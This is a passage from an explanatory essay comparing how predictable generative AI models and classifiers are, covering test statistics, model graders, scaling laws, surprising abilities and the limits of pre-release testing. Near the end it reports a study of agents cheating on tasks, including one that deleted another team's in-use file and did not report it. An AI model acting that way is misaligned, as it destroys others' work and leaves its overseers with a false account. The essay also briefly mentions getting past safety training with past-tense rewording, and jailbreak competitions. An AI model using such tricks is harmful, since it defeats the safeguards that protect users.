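# How predictable generative AI models are compared with classifiers, and what this means for testing and oversight

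## What classifiers and generative models do, and how each is tested

A classifier is a machine-learning system that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are programs that sort chest X-rays into healthy and diseased. A generative model produces something new, such as a paragraph, a picture, a piece of software or a series of actions on a computer. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are generative models of text.

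Engineers have long tested classifiers with a simple method that has a known margin of error. Researchers disagree about how much of that method applies to generative models. The answer matters to the companies that decide whether a model is safe to release, and to the regulators who have to judge those decisions largely from test results.

### From an input to a label

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an article on copyright, explains classifiers using the example of a program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs. The program turns a picture into numbers and feeds them through a long calculation, whose adjustable settings are the model's weights. The calculation produces two scores, one per label. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the program returns the label with the higher probability.

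During training, an algorithm uses many labelled pictures to adjust the classifier's weights until its answers improve. After that, the weights stay fixed, and the same picture gets the same label every time. If the only available labels are "cat" and "dog", the classifier will give one of them even to a photograph of an aeroplane.

### From a prompt to a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary is the list of tokens it can output. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) gives a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens for OpenAI's early model GPT-2 and about 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3.1.

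Given a prompt, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax again turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

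Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann use the example "In the summer, I like to go to the", which could sensibly end with "beach", "pool" or "park". Suppose a model gives these three words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the random draw favours likely words. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying the softmax, so a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%. At zero, by convention, the software always picks "beach".

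The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pre-training, the algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in real text. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) describes the aim as estimating the conditional distribution, or how likely each token is given the text around it. Post-training then refines the model, for example by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check.

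Each turn of the loop is a classification in which the input is the text so far, the labels are the tokens, and the model scores every token. Wu and Papyan trained many small language models on simple children's stories and treated the task as sorting contexts into 29,233 classes, one for each token that occurs in the stories.

Randomness does not distinguish classifiers from generative models either. A developer could sample a classifier's label, or set a language model's temperature to zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper written at the AI company Anthropic, points out that a tester need not sample answers to a multiple-choice question. If the model gives its answer in the first token, the tester can read off the probability of the correct answer. Used this way, a language model is in practice a classifier. This method does not work when the model writes out its reasoning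 before answering, as many current models do.

The remaining difference between classifiers and generative models is that generative models produce longer and more open-ended output. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If a model gives its most likely token a 90% probability at each of 200 steps, each step is fairly predictable, but the text made up of those tokens has a probability of only 0.9 to the power of 200, or about seven in ten billion.

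Each step also depends on the earlier ones. Once the software has drawn "pool", the model continues a text about a pool, so one early draw can change everything after it. Wu and Papyan trained their models in the usual way, on the true preceding text rather than the models' own predictions, but in use, the model's own draws make up more and more of the preceding text. An agent, which is a model that acts through tools over many steps, also depends on what the tools return.

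A generative model can have far more possible outputs than a classifier. An image classifier might have 1,000 labels, so a test on 10,000 pictures can cover each label ten times. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000²⁰⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰⁰, possible texts of 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). This figure overstates the difference, because nearly all of those texts are gibberish that a good model would almost never produce. But even with only two sensible tokens at each step, there would be more than 10⁶⁰ texts, and a test could cover only a tiny fraction of them.

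The same holds for generative models that do not work token by token. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and clean it up in stages until a whole picture appears. Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, treats complex output as the defining feature of generative AI in general. For example, there are about 10^130 possible chains of 100 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. No training set could hold enough information to determine which parts of a space that large are real possibilities, so Rathkopf expects any generative model to get some of them wrong.

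A model's "output distribution" is the set of probabilities it gives to all the outputs it could produce for one input. For the cat-and-dog program, this is two numbers. Nobody can write down the full distribution for a chatbot, so testers learn about it by drawing samples.

### The classical test

Before training a classifier, its developer sets aside some of the labelled examples as a held-out test set. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* treats this split as the one trick the field depends on, with developers free to do what they like with the training data and models ranked by their results on the test data.

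A test estimates a classifier's error rate from a sample, as an opinion poll estimates public opinion. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, distinguishes the share of test examples the classifier gets wrong from the share it would get wrong across all the examples the source could supply. Only the second matters to a user, and the first is an estimate of it. If the measured error rate is p and the test has n examples, the standard error of the estimate is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p.

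If a classifier mislabels 200 of 10,000 test pictures, its measured error rate is 2%. The standard error is the square root of 0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000, or 0.14 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7% to 2.3%. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many pictures. With 10,000 pictures, the margin is largest for a classifier that is wrong half the time, at about one percentage point either way.

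This is a strong result for a test that takes little effort, and the tester doesn't need to understand how the classifier works inside. But the result is only an error rate, so it can't be used to predict which of the next hundred pictures the classifier will get wrong.

The calculation rests on three assumptions. The first is that the test examples come from the same source as the inputs the classifier will receive in use, with each example drawn independently of the others. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* presents a version of this as the field's standard setting, with training and test data drawn independently from identical distributions. Manduchi, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *On the Challenges and Opportunities in Generative AI*, object that real data are often correlated, for instance when several measurements come from one person.

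The effect can be large. Miller computed the standard error for an Anthropic model on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Allowing for the grouping of questions by passage made the standard error three times as large. Distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in the test and those in use, is a bigger problem, and it has affected classifiers as well as generative models.

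The test also needs a known right answer for every example. Someone has already labelled each picture, so the tester only has to check whether the classifier's label matches.

Finally, the textbook's reasoning applies only to a fixed classifier that its builders chose without using the test set. If they look at the score, change the model and test it again on the same pictures, the new score is no longer a fair estimate.

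Generative systems have more parts that can change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes the model from the system around it, which may add filters, web access and other software. Once the system is deployed, the public or the company that built it uses the whole system for real tasks. Developers often keep updating it after that, and some systems also adapt to what they encounter in use.

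The temperature setting is also part of the system under test. Testers sometimes lower it to get steadier scores. Miller advises against this, using the example of a set of true-or-false questions on which the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and one. At a temperature of 1, the model scores 67% on average. At zero, it scores 75%, because it always gives the answer it considers more likely, and that answer is correct on three quarters of the questions. The weights are the same in both cases, but the 75% score doesn't describe how the model performs for users at the normal temperature.

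### Who marks an open-ended answer?

Open-ended output strains the assumption of a known right answer more directly than it strains the other two. The problem arises even with a single token. More than half of the sequences in Wu and Papyan's stories begin "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in only three quarters of those. A model that sees only these four words and predicts a comma will be wrong a quarter of the time, however much it is trained, even though the other continuations are also good English.

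Some generative tasks have a clear test of correctness. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) contrasts two kinds of benchmark, or standard test set. The first kind includes multiple-choice questions, which have an answer key, and programming problems, which come with small automatic tests that the code either passes or fails. In the second kind, such as writing feedback on a student's faulty program, many quite different answers would be acceptable, so a grader has to read and judge each one. The grader may be a person, a program or another language model.

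Language models are the cheap choice for grading, but they make errors of their own. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists known biases of model graders, which tend to favour longer answers, answers in a certain position, and answers they wrote themselves. *Beyond Consensus* adds that they recognise correct answers well but incorrect ones poorly. Most testing setups nevertheless treat the grader's verdict as the truth or correct it with rules of thumb, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026).

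Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out what this does to a score. Two numbers describe the grader. Its sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it marks as correct, and its specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it marks as incorrect. If the true share of correct answers is θ, the expected score is

sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

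The main example is a grader that marks 90% of right answers as right (its sensitivity) and 70% of wrong answers as wrong (its specificity). A model that is right half the time scores 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The two kinds of error cancel out only when a model is right 75% of the time. The grader scores weaker models too high and stronger ones too low, which makes the gap between them look smaller than it is.

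If a chatbot truly fails on 2% of prompts, as in the earlier case, the same grader will wrongly fail a tenth of the good answers and miss some of the bad ones, giving a measured failure rate of 11.2%. With 10,000 graded answers, the usual formula gives an interval from 10.6% to 11.8%, which is narrow but far from the true rate. Grading more answers would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

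The tester can correct for the grader's errors by having people mark a smaller calibration set by hand, using it to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and then solving the equation above for θ. In simulations by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected ones almost never did. However, the corrected intervals are wider. In one case from the same work, with the same imperfect grader and an unlimited supply of graded answers, it took about 200 hand-marked examples to get the interval under ten points wide, compared with about half a point for the picture classifier.

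A model grader may also fail to improve the test. On Chatbot Arena, a benchmark on which people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven model graders was accurate enough to beat using the human marks directly as the test. On an easier benchmark, a small model was accurate enough. Stronger graders came closer to the required accuracy on Chatbot Arena, so newer models may well reach it.

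All of this depends on treating the human verdict as the truth. Lee, Zeng and colleagues assume that people agree, or that an agreed procedure settles their disputes. But two competent teachers might mark the same feedback comment on a student's program differently, and then there is no fixed θ to estimate until someone writes down what counts as acceptable.

### Four things one might want to predict

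People who call a model predictable may mean different things. The most literal meaning is that one can predict the system's output for a particular input. A tester can run an input through a fixed classifier once and know what it will return for that input from then on. When a chatbot runs at its normal temperature, the exact wording of its reply can't be predicted unless the reply is short, but some features may still be easy to predict, such as whether it gets a simple sum right.

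A second target is the rate of a behaviour, meaning how often it occurs over many inputs and many sampled answers. The classical test estimates such a rate. For a generative model, the estimate depends on chance in both the choice of questions and the sampling of answers. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software tool for comparing test results, warns that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the results. If the questions range evenly from ones the model never gets right to ones it always does, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third and six cut it by five ninths. Only adding more questions reduces the variance that comes from the choice of questions.

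Rates can reflect both a model's capability, which is what it can do when well prompted and equipped, and its propensity, which is what it tends to do under given conditions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, at $15. A model may be able to work that out and still take the $10 because it tends to be cautious, while a reckless model tries for the $500.

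In the study's mathematical account, more capability never lowers the chance of success, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak for the task. The study measured four propensities in six families of language models, using three-option questions easy enough that a lack of ability would not distort the results. The measurements also helped predict performance on held-out tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted success better than either did alone. These results are encouraging for forecasting behaviour from tests, but answering three-option questions is much closer to classification than open-ended generation is.

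Predicting what a developer's next model will be able to do is harder, because there is nothing to test yet. The classical method's interval describes only one finished system, so forecasts have to come from trends across earlier and smaller models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that capabilities will keep growing until 2030 but describes substantial uncertainty about which new ones will appear.

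The last target is behaviour after release. The inputs then come from real users, the system may have tools and memory that the test left out, and updates may have changed it since, so even a carefully measured rate may no longer hold. The same report describes an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice because they miss the complexity of real tasks.

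## The view that generative models are unpredictable in a way classifiers are not

Some researchers think that a generative model can surprise its developers even after careful testing, and that better statistics would not solve the problem. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), then at Anthropic, made the case for this view in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They argued that developers cannot forecast what a larger generative model will be able to do, what people will ask of it, or what it will answer, even though they can forecast quite precisely how well it will predict text on average.

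The paper breaks this down into four features: general performance improves smoothly as models grow, specific abilities can appear abruptly, the inputs are open-ended, and so are the outputs.

### Smooth improvement on average

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.3, and 90% gives 0.1. The model's overall loss is the average over a large and varied body of text.

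This average falls in a regular way as developers add training text, computing power and parameters (another name for the model's weights). The fitted formula, called a scaling law, usually has the form

L(a) = k × a^(−α) + E.

Here a is the amount of one ingredient, such as the number of parameters. E is the loss that would remain however much of that ingredient the developer added, and k and α are constants fitted to existing models. If α were 0.1, every tenfold increase in a would remove about a fifth of the loss above E. Measured losses follow such curves very closely over several orders of magnitude, so a developer can estimate roughly how much of the ingredient a given loss will require before training the model.

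Performance on some individual tasks improves just as steadily. Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict how people would rate films from one to five, given those people's ratings of other films. The typical error fell from 1.06 for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest. Predicting each film's average rating would have produced an error of 0.98, and the best specialised system had an error of 0.82. Extending the trend, they estimated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match the specialised system, which would be impractical. Such a forecast is useful to an investor even though it doesn't show which films the model will get wrong.

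### Abrupt changes in particular abilities

On other tasks, the performance of smaller models did not show how well larger ones would do. Accuracy on three-digit addition stayed below 1% for versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters, then reached 8% for the 13-billion-parameter version and 80% for the 175-billion-parameter version.

Ganguli and colleagues give two more examples from the same period. On a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing would score 25%, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. When a Google model roughly doubled in size, the share of its programs that solved a given programming problem rose from 6% to 13%, after barely changing over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

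These models are long obsolete, and researchers still dispute whether such jumps are real or come from the way the tasks are scored. Ganguli and colleagues had no count of how common the jumps were, but their impression was that they happened in a minority of tasks and were not especially rare.

A model's average loss can fall smoothly even when its performance on particular tasks changes abruptly, because each task contributes so little to the average. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a smaller model gives the right answer a probability of 10% while a larger one gives it 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by 2.2, but the average loss falls by only 0.00002, so a developer watching the average would not notice that the model had learned to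 add.

That explains how one jump can stay hidden, but not why many jumps add up to such a regular curve. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models learn knowledge and skills in discrete chunks, starting with the ones they need most often. If a few chunks are needed very often and the rest more and more rarely, in the right mathematical proportions, the total loss follows a power law. The theory worked on toy data, but the evidence from real language models was tentative.

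Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) provided much more direct evidence in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They did more than 110 training runs on real text, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens, and tracked the loss on individual tokens in a fixed set of texts. A typical token's loss stayed high for a while, dropped over a short stretch of training, and then levelled off. The drops had much the same shape and differed mainly in timing, and they became less frequent as training went on. Adding them together reproduced the smooth loss curve, whether the researchers varied the length of training, the amount of data or the size of the model. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a model goes through many breakthroughs as it trains, and that averaging the loss over all the data conceals most of them.

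This work supports the claim that smooth averages hide abrupt changes, but it doesn't show that the changes are unpredictable. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that the same token's loss dropped at about the same point in separate runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. Someone who has trained a model once can therefore predict fairly well when a second copy will learn the same things. This is little help to a developer training a larger model than anyone has trained before, and learning to predict one token is a much smaller change than gaining an ability like writing malware.

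### Inputs that nobody thought to test

The developer of a picture classifier decides what it is for, but users of a language model can find purposes its developer never considered, because the model accepts any text. An early example was AI Dungeon, a game whose makers had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players discovered that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic they liked, which in effect gave them access to the whole of GPT-3.

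Ganguli and colleagues ran an experiment to show how an unwanted ability can appear without anyone noticing. They tested whether a language model could predict reoffending, a task they think nobody should use one for. They used ProPublica's data on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Each record included whether the person went on to reoffend and a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime within two years. COMPAS uses 137 facts about each person, not including race, but ProPublica, a news organisation, had found its scores inaccurate and racially biased.

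The researchers gave language models of various sizes a short description of each defendant, listing their sex, age, current charge, earlier convictions and juvenile record. The prompt asked whether the person would commit another crime within two years and included 50 solved examples, which made up less than 1% of the data. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. They tried the prompt with and without the defendant's race.

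Accuracy rose with model size. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, close to COMPAS's 66%. Including race made no significant difference.

Including race in the prompt raised the largest language model's false-positive rate for Black defendants relative to its rate for white defendants. The false-positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend but whom the system had predicted would. If the rates for the two groups were equal, the ratio between them would be 1. The language model's rate was 1.5 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones when the prompt left out race, and 2.21 times as high when it included race. For COMPAS, the ratio was 1.92.

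The language model had a higher ratio than COMPAS but a lower false-positive rate for both Black and white defendants. With race included, its rates were 30% for Black defendants and 12.6% for white defendants, compared with 45% and 24% for COMPAS. (Dividing 30 by 12.6 gives about 2.4 rather than 2.21, so one of the published figures must be slightly off.) Ganguli and colleagues add that there are many other measures of fairness, that no system can satisfy all of them at once, and that crime records like these contain errors and biases.

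Nobody had trained these models to predict crime. A developer who looked only at the average loss would have had no sign that they could do it almost as well as a commercial product, or that their predictions would be biased. This is good evidence that models can have uses their developers haven't noticed, but not that those uses appear abruptly, since accuracy improved with size and the false-positive ratio climbed smoothly from about 12 billion parameters. The 50 examples also contributed to the results, and the researchers think the model picked up part of its bias from them.

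The experiment was an ordinary classifier test, with two permitted answers and a known outcome for every defendant. Measuring the error rates was easy once the researchers had thought of the task. It is harder for a developer to think of this task, and all the others like it, before a user does.

### Outputs that vary even when the topic is fixed

Knowing the input isn't enough to predict the output either. When Ganguli and colleagues asked an AI assistant to tell them something offensive, it listed offensive things that other AI systems had supposedly done. The systems were real, but the assistant got important details of the incidents wrong and gave misleading answers when asked whether it was sure. A tester who had prepared for insults would not have been checking for factual errors.

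The researchers also measured toxicity, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. They took 1,000 passages from the internet, half of them toxic, and had models of each size write 25 continuations per passage. An automatic detector scored every continuation from 0 to 1. After allowing for the toxicity of the passages, the average score rose steadily with model size, so the models that were better at predicting text also wrote more toxic text. The detector was a weakness of the test because such programs can be biased against some minority groups and people disagree about what counts as toxic.

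This result supports the case for unpredictability less well than the others do. Individual continuations varied, but their average followed a regular trend that someone could have extended to the next model. The result does show that a falling loss doesn't guarantee better behaviour. Developers now train their models to avoid such language, so the trend doesn't necessarily describe current chatbots.

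### The same case for systems in wide use

By 2025, hundreds of millions of people were using generative models, and the debate had shifted from what larger models might do to how to assess the ones already in use. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which Deep Ganguli co-authored, described three difficulties that set generative AI apart.

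One difficulty is that developers of generative AI deliberately leave its purpose open, whereas computers and medicines have intended purposes, even though people also use them for others. Testers of generative AI therefore have nothing precise to measure and end up with vague targets such as "general intelligence".

Another argument for this view is that the same input can lead to different outputs, which makes it hard to trace a behaviour back to a choice about the training data or the design. How much outputs vary in practice has to be measured. *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* (2026) raises the same problem for user studies, where measures such as error rates rely on a system behaving consistently.

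The third difficulty, which had hardly come up in 2022, is that people now talk to chatbots for months, and the effects may build up in ways that no single reply reveals. A user could become unhealthily dependent on a chatbot even if each of its messages would pass inspection. An X-ray classifier doesn't have this problem, because it handles each image separately and has no relationship with the patient. Testers have been slow to adapt. Weidinger and colleagues cite a finding that by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is still little long-term research on sustained chatbot use.

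In the legal paper *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) name three properties that made older systems testable. Evaluators knew what the system was supposed to do, could define the range of inputs it would receive, and could expect other evaluators to get the same result. They argue that all three properties disappear when a model has no specific task. Testers then measure general abilities such as reasoning instead, but these are often only loosely related to how well a model does a particular job. Companies that build products on the model can also change its behaviour considerably through further training or different prompts.

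On this account, whether a system is narrow or general matters more than the form of its output. Wang, Selbst and colleagues still count a general-purpose model as general-purpose after someone has adapted it to make predictions. By the same reasoning, a generative model that only wrote captions for X-rays would be easier to test than a chatbot, even though it also produced free text.

### What a passed test leaves open

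If nobody can list all the possible inputs, a test covers only those that somebody thought of. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can therefore set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but never an upper one. A tester who sees a model succeed at a task knows that it can do at least that much, but a failure shows only that this attempt didn't work. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI.

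Their main example is a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit a common type of software flaw. The model succeeded in 5% of cases in the original test. Another team then gave it better supporting software, and it succeeded in 71% of cases on the first attempt and in all of them when allowed several attempts. The original test had therefore greatly understated what the model could do.

Something similar applies to harmful behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who got past a model's safety training by phrasing harmful requests in the past tense. A model might refuse every request in a large test set and still comply when one is slightly reworded. The report contrasts AI with older safety-critical industries, where systems often have to meet a numerical reliability standard. Nobody can yet give a robust figure of that kind for a specific harmful behaviour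 in an AI system.

These researchers all want to keep testing. Ganguli and colleagues call for tools that search many prompts for new abilities, in addition to fixed tests for known ones. They also want more effort to attack models before release to find their weaknesses. Weidinger and colleagues would concentrate on high-risk uses such as medicine and law, and would watch for harm after release, as drug regulators do. Wang, Selbst and colleagues think the law should generally regulate particular uses and their effects. They criticise a Californian bill, vetoed by the governor, that would have made developers assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm. They argue that the answer depends on what others later do with the model.

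### Do unlisted inputs mean unknown rates?

One reply is that nobody can list all the inputs to an image classifier either. A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, has about 10^24,000 possible versions. A test on 10,000 pictures still gives a narrow margin of error, because the margin depends on the number of test examples and not on the number of possible inputs. Similarly, a tester who could draw test prompts from the same source as the prompts a chatbot receives in use could estimate how often it fails without knowing every way it might fail.

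If a model answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set correctly, Barnett and Thiergart would expect it to do about as well on other questions from that set. But they argue that real tasks don't come from standard sets. The test questions are a substitute for real tasks, and the score doesn't show how good a substitute they are.

A passed test does put a limit on the overall failure rate, but that limit depends on the share of requests in use that are of kinds the test didn't cover, which nobody knows before release. Suppose a model fails on 1% of requests of the kinds that a test covers, and 5% of requests in use are of other kinds. The failure rate on those other requests could be anything from zero to 100%, so the overall rate could be anywhere from just under 1% to just under 6%. If 30% of requests were of other kinds, the overall rate could be as high as about 31%.

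That share can also change, because people invent new uses once they have the model, and some look for inputs that make it fail. The AI Dungeon players who wanted to escape the game chose their prompts deliberately, and a trick that one player publishes can quickly become common. A sample of 10,000 separate prompts also contains no observations of effects that build up over months, such as those on a person who talks to the same chatbot every day for a year.

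This answer is convincing for an unreleased model and for failures that people are actively trying to cause. It is weaker for everyday errors in a system that has been running for months, because its developer can sample real conversations. Even then, a grader has to know what kinds of failure to look for.

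## The view that generative models are predictable when rates are measured

Other researchers accept that nobody can predict what a chatbot will write, but think this often matters less than it seems to. A company that answers customers' questions with a chatbot needs to know how often the replies are wrong or rude. It can estimate this by counting such replies in a sample, without knowing how the next one will be worded. An insurer similarly sets premiums from the share of houses that burn down each year, without knowing which ones will.

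Counting works because a grader marks every output yes or no, however many different texts the model could have written. Random sampling even helps. A frozen model's weights stay fixed and nothing carries over from one query to the next, so repeated runs of a prompt are independent draws from the same output distribution, which pollsters and insurers rarely get.

### Predicting success instead of wording

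Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2023) proposed a research programme along these lines in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*. They define predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate the "key validity indicators" of AI systems, together with their users and tasks. These are measurable outcomes that somebody cares about, such as whether an answer is correct or safe. One of their examples is a language model that writes marketing speeches. The client wants an original speech, perhaps even a surprising one, so predicting the text would be of little use. But the client does want to predict whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offensive content and persuade people to buy.

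Zhou and colleagues argue that predictability should take priority over performance. If a delivery robot fails to deliver a parcel, they care less about explaining the failure than about whether anyone could have predicted it. Legal liability often depends on whether a harm was foreseeable, and people can't oversee a system well if they have no idea when it will go wrong. But predictability can't take absolute priority, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. Zhou and colleagues recognise this and look for the best trade-off between predictability and performance.

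They don't think an overall rate is enough. They imagine six self-driving cars that all have the same average performance, 62.5%. One car's results depend on how winding the road is and another's on how foggy it is. Two depend on both, and the last two follow no simple pattern. A passenger about to set off into fog would learn much more from the second car's record in fog than from its 62.5% average.

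Their formal measure of unpredictability is the average error of the best predictor that someone could build within a given limit on data and computing power. One way to score the error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0.

Suppose two models each complete 70% of their tasks. One has a 70% chance of success on every task, so the best forecast is always 70%, and its average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. More research can't reduce that error. The other model always succeeds at short tasks and always fails at long ones, so anyone who has spotted the pattern can forecast its results with zero error. The definition includes the budget because a system may look random until somebody finds the pattern. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark of how predictable language models' scores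 are, uses a version of the same definition.

The predictor can be a person, the model's own estimate of its confidence, or a separate program trained on past results. Some predictors use only the request, so they can reject it before the model runs. Others, such as content filters, run after the model has produced its output, which makes prediction easier.

A good predictor lets a developer work out a system's "validity envelope", the conditions under which it should work well enough to use. For example, a model might answer 70% of questions correctly overall, and a predictor might pick out 60% of the questions, on which the model is right 95% of the time. The model would then be right on only about a third of the remaining questions. If a company sent the remaining questions to a human, its service would be fairly dependable even though the model is unreliable.

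### How precise is a measured rate?

If a behaviour occurs in 30% of 10,000 independent runs, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10,000), or 0.46 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 29.1% to 30.9%. The calculation is the same for an image classifier and for an agent that writes software.

However, this only holds if the runs are independent, and 10,000 runs could mean 10,000 prompts tried once each or 100 prompts tried 100 times each. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. Each score then combines the model's average result on that question with random variation in the particular answer. Repeating a question averages out the variation in its answers, but not the differences between questions.

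With K answers to each of n questions, the variance of the measured rate is

(V + W/K) / n.

V is the variance in the model's true rate from one question to another, and W is the average variance from sampling the answers. Suppose half of all prompts trigger the behaviour 10% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. Then V is 0.04 and W is 0.17. Trying 10,000 prompts once each gives a standard error of 0.46 percentage points, but trying 100 prompts 100 times each gives 2.0 points. With the larger error, a measured rate of 30% has a 95% interval from 26% to 34%.

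A tester who cared only about those 100 prompts could ignore V, and the standard error would be 0.41 points. The same data can therefore be enough to estimate the rate on the tested prompts precisely, while the rate on other prompts remains quite uncertain.

Related questions, such as those about a single passage in the DROP reading test, cause a similar problem. To allow for them, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences:

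clustered SE = √(SE² + S/n²).

SE is the ordinary standard error. To get S, the tester takes each pair of questions from the same group, multiplies the two scores' differences from the overall average, and adds up the products, counting every pair twice. When a model tends to do well or badly on a whole group, most products are positive and the standard error grows. When the scores within groups are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out. In the extreme case, 10,000 questions come in 1,000 groups of ten and the model always gets either every question in a group right or every one wrong. The test is then only as precise as one with 1,000 questions.

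On MGSM, a set of school maths problems translated into many languages, the correction raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.86 to 1.62 points. That makes the test about as informative as one with between a quarter and a third as many questions, all unrelated. On RACE-H, a reading test, the standard error rose only from 0.46 to 0.51 points. Miller thinks the intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading tests were probably too narrow because Meta left this correction out.

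The same method works for repeated runs if the tester groups the answers by question. These statistics are not new. The paper on *evalci* describes every routine in that software as decades old.

Comparisons between models can be more precise than their separate scores suggest. If two models answer the same questions and tend to do badly on the same ones, the tester can take the difference in score on each question and average the differences. If the two models' scores vary equally from question to question and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated difference, compared with treating the scores as independent, without requiring more questions.

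### One success in eight tries, or eight

A rate per run also determines how a model will do over several runs. Suppose a model succeeds at one task with probability p and starts afresh each time. Pass@k is the chance that it succeeds at least once in k tries, which equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass^k is the chance that it succeeds every time, which is p^k. The gap between them is already wide at eight tries:

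| Success rate per try | At least one success in eight (pass@8) | Eight successes in eight (pass^8) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94% | 0.007% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 92% |

Pass@k is the better measure of what a model can do. It also suits uses where somebody can easily check the results and discard the failures, such as mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. The same applies to an attacker trying to break into a system, who may need only one success.

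Pass^k matters when people have to rely on every result. An agent that handles a refund correctly 90% of the time has a less than 50% chance of getting the next eight similar refunds all right. It is also almost certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts, so a developer who reports that figure and a customer who calls the agent undependable can both be right.

These formulas don't work on a success rate averaged over different tasks. A model with an average success rate of 90% might have a 90% chance on every task, in which case the table applies. But it might always succeed at nine tasks in ten and never at the tenth. Then pass@8 and pass^8 both average 90%, and more attempts don't change either figure. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to run each task several times and calculate the figures for each task separately.

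Attempts by people are even less alike. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests from the AI security company Gray Swan, includes competitions in which people try to get past models' safeguards. It lists 4,508 participants who made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. If each attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, a person who made 100 attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, but only 1,179 of them (26%) ever succeeded. Some people probably made only a few attempts, and some must be much better at it than others.

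### Cheating rates for 20 models

The tracker also has a good example of rates that distinguish models. Gray Swan measured how often 20 models cheated on ordinary agent tasks, and reported each model's share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

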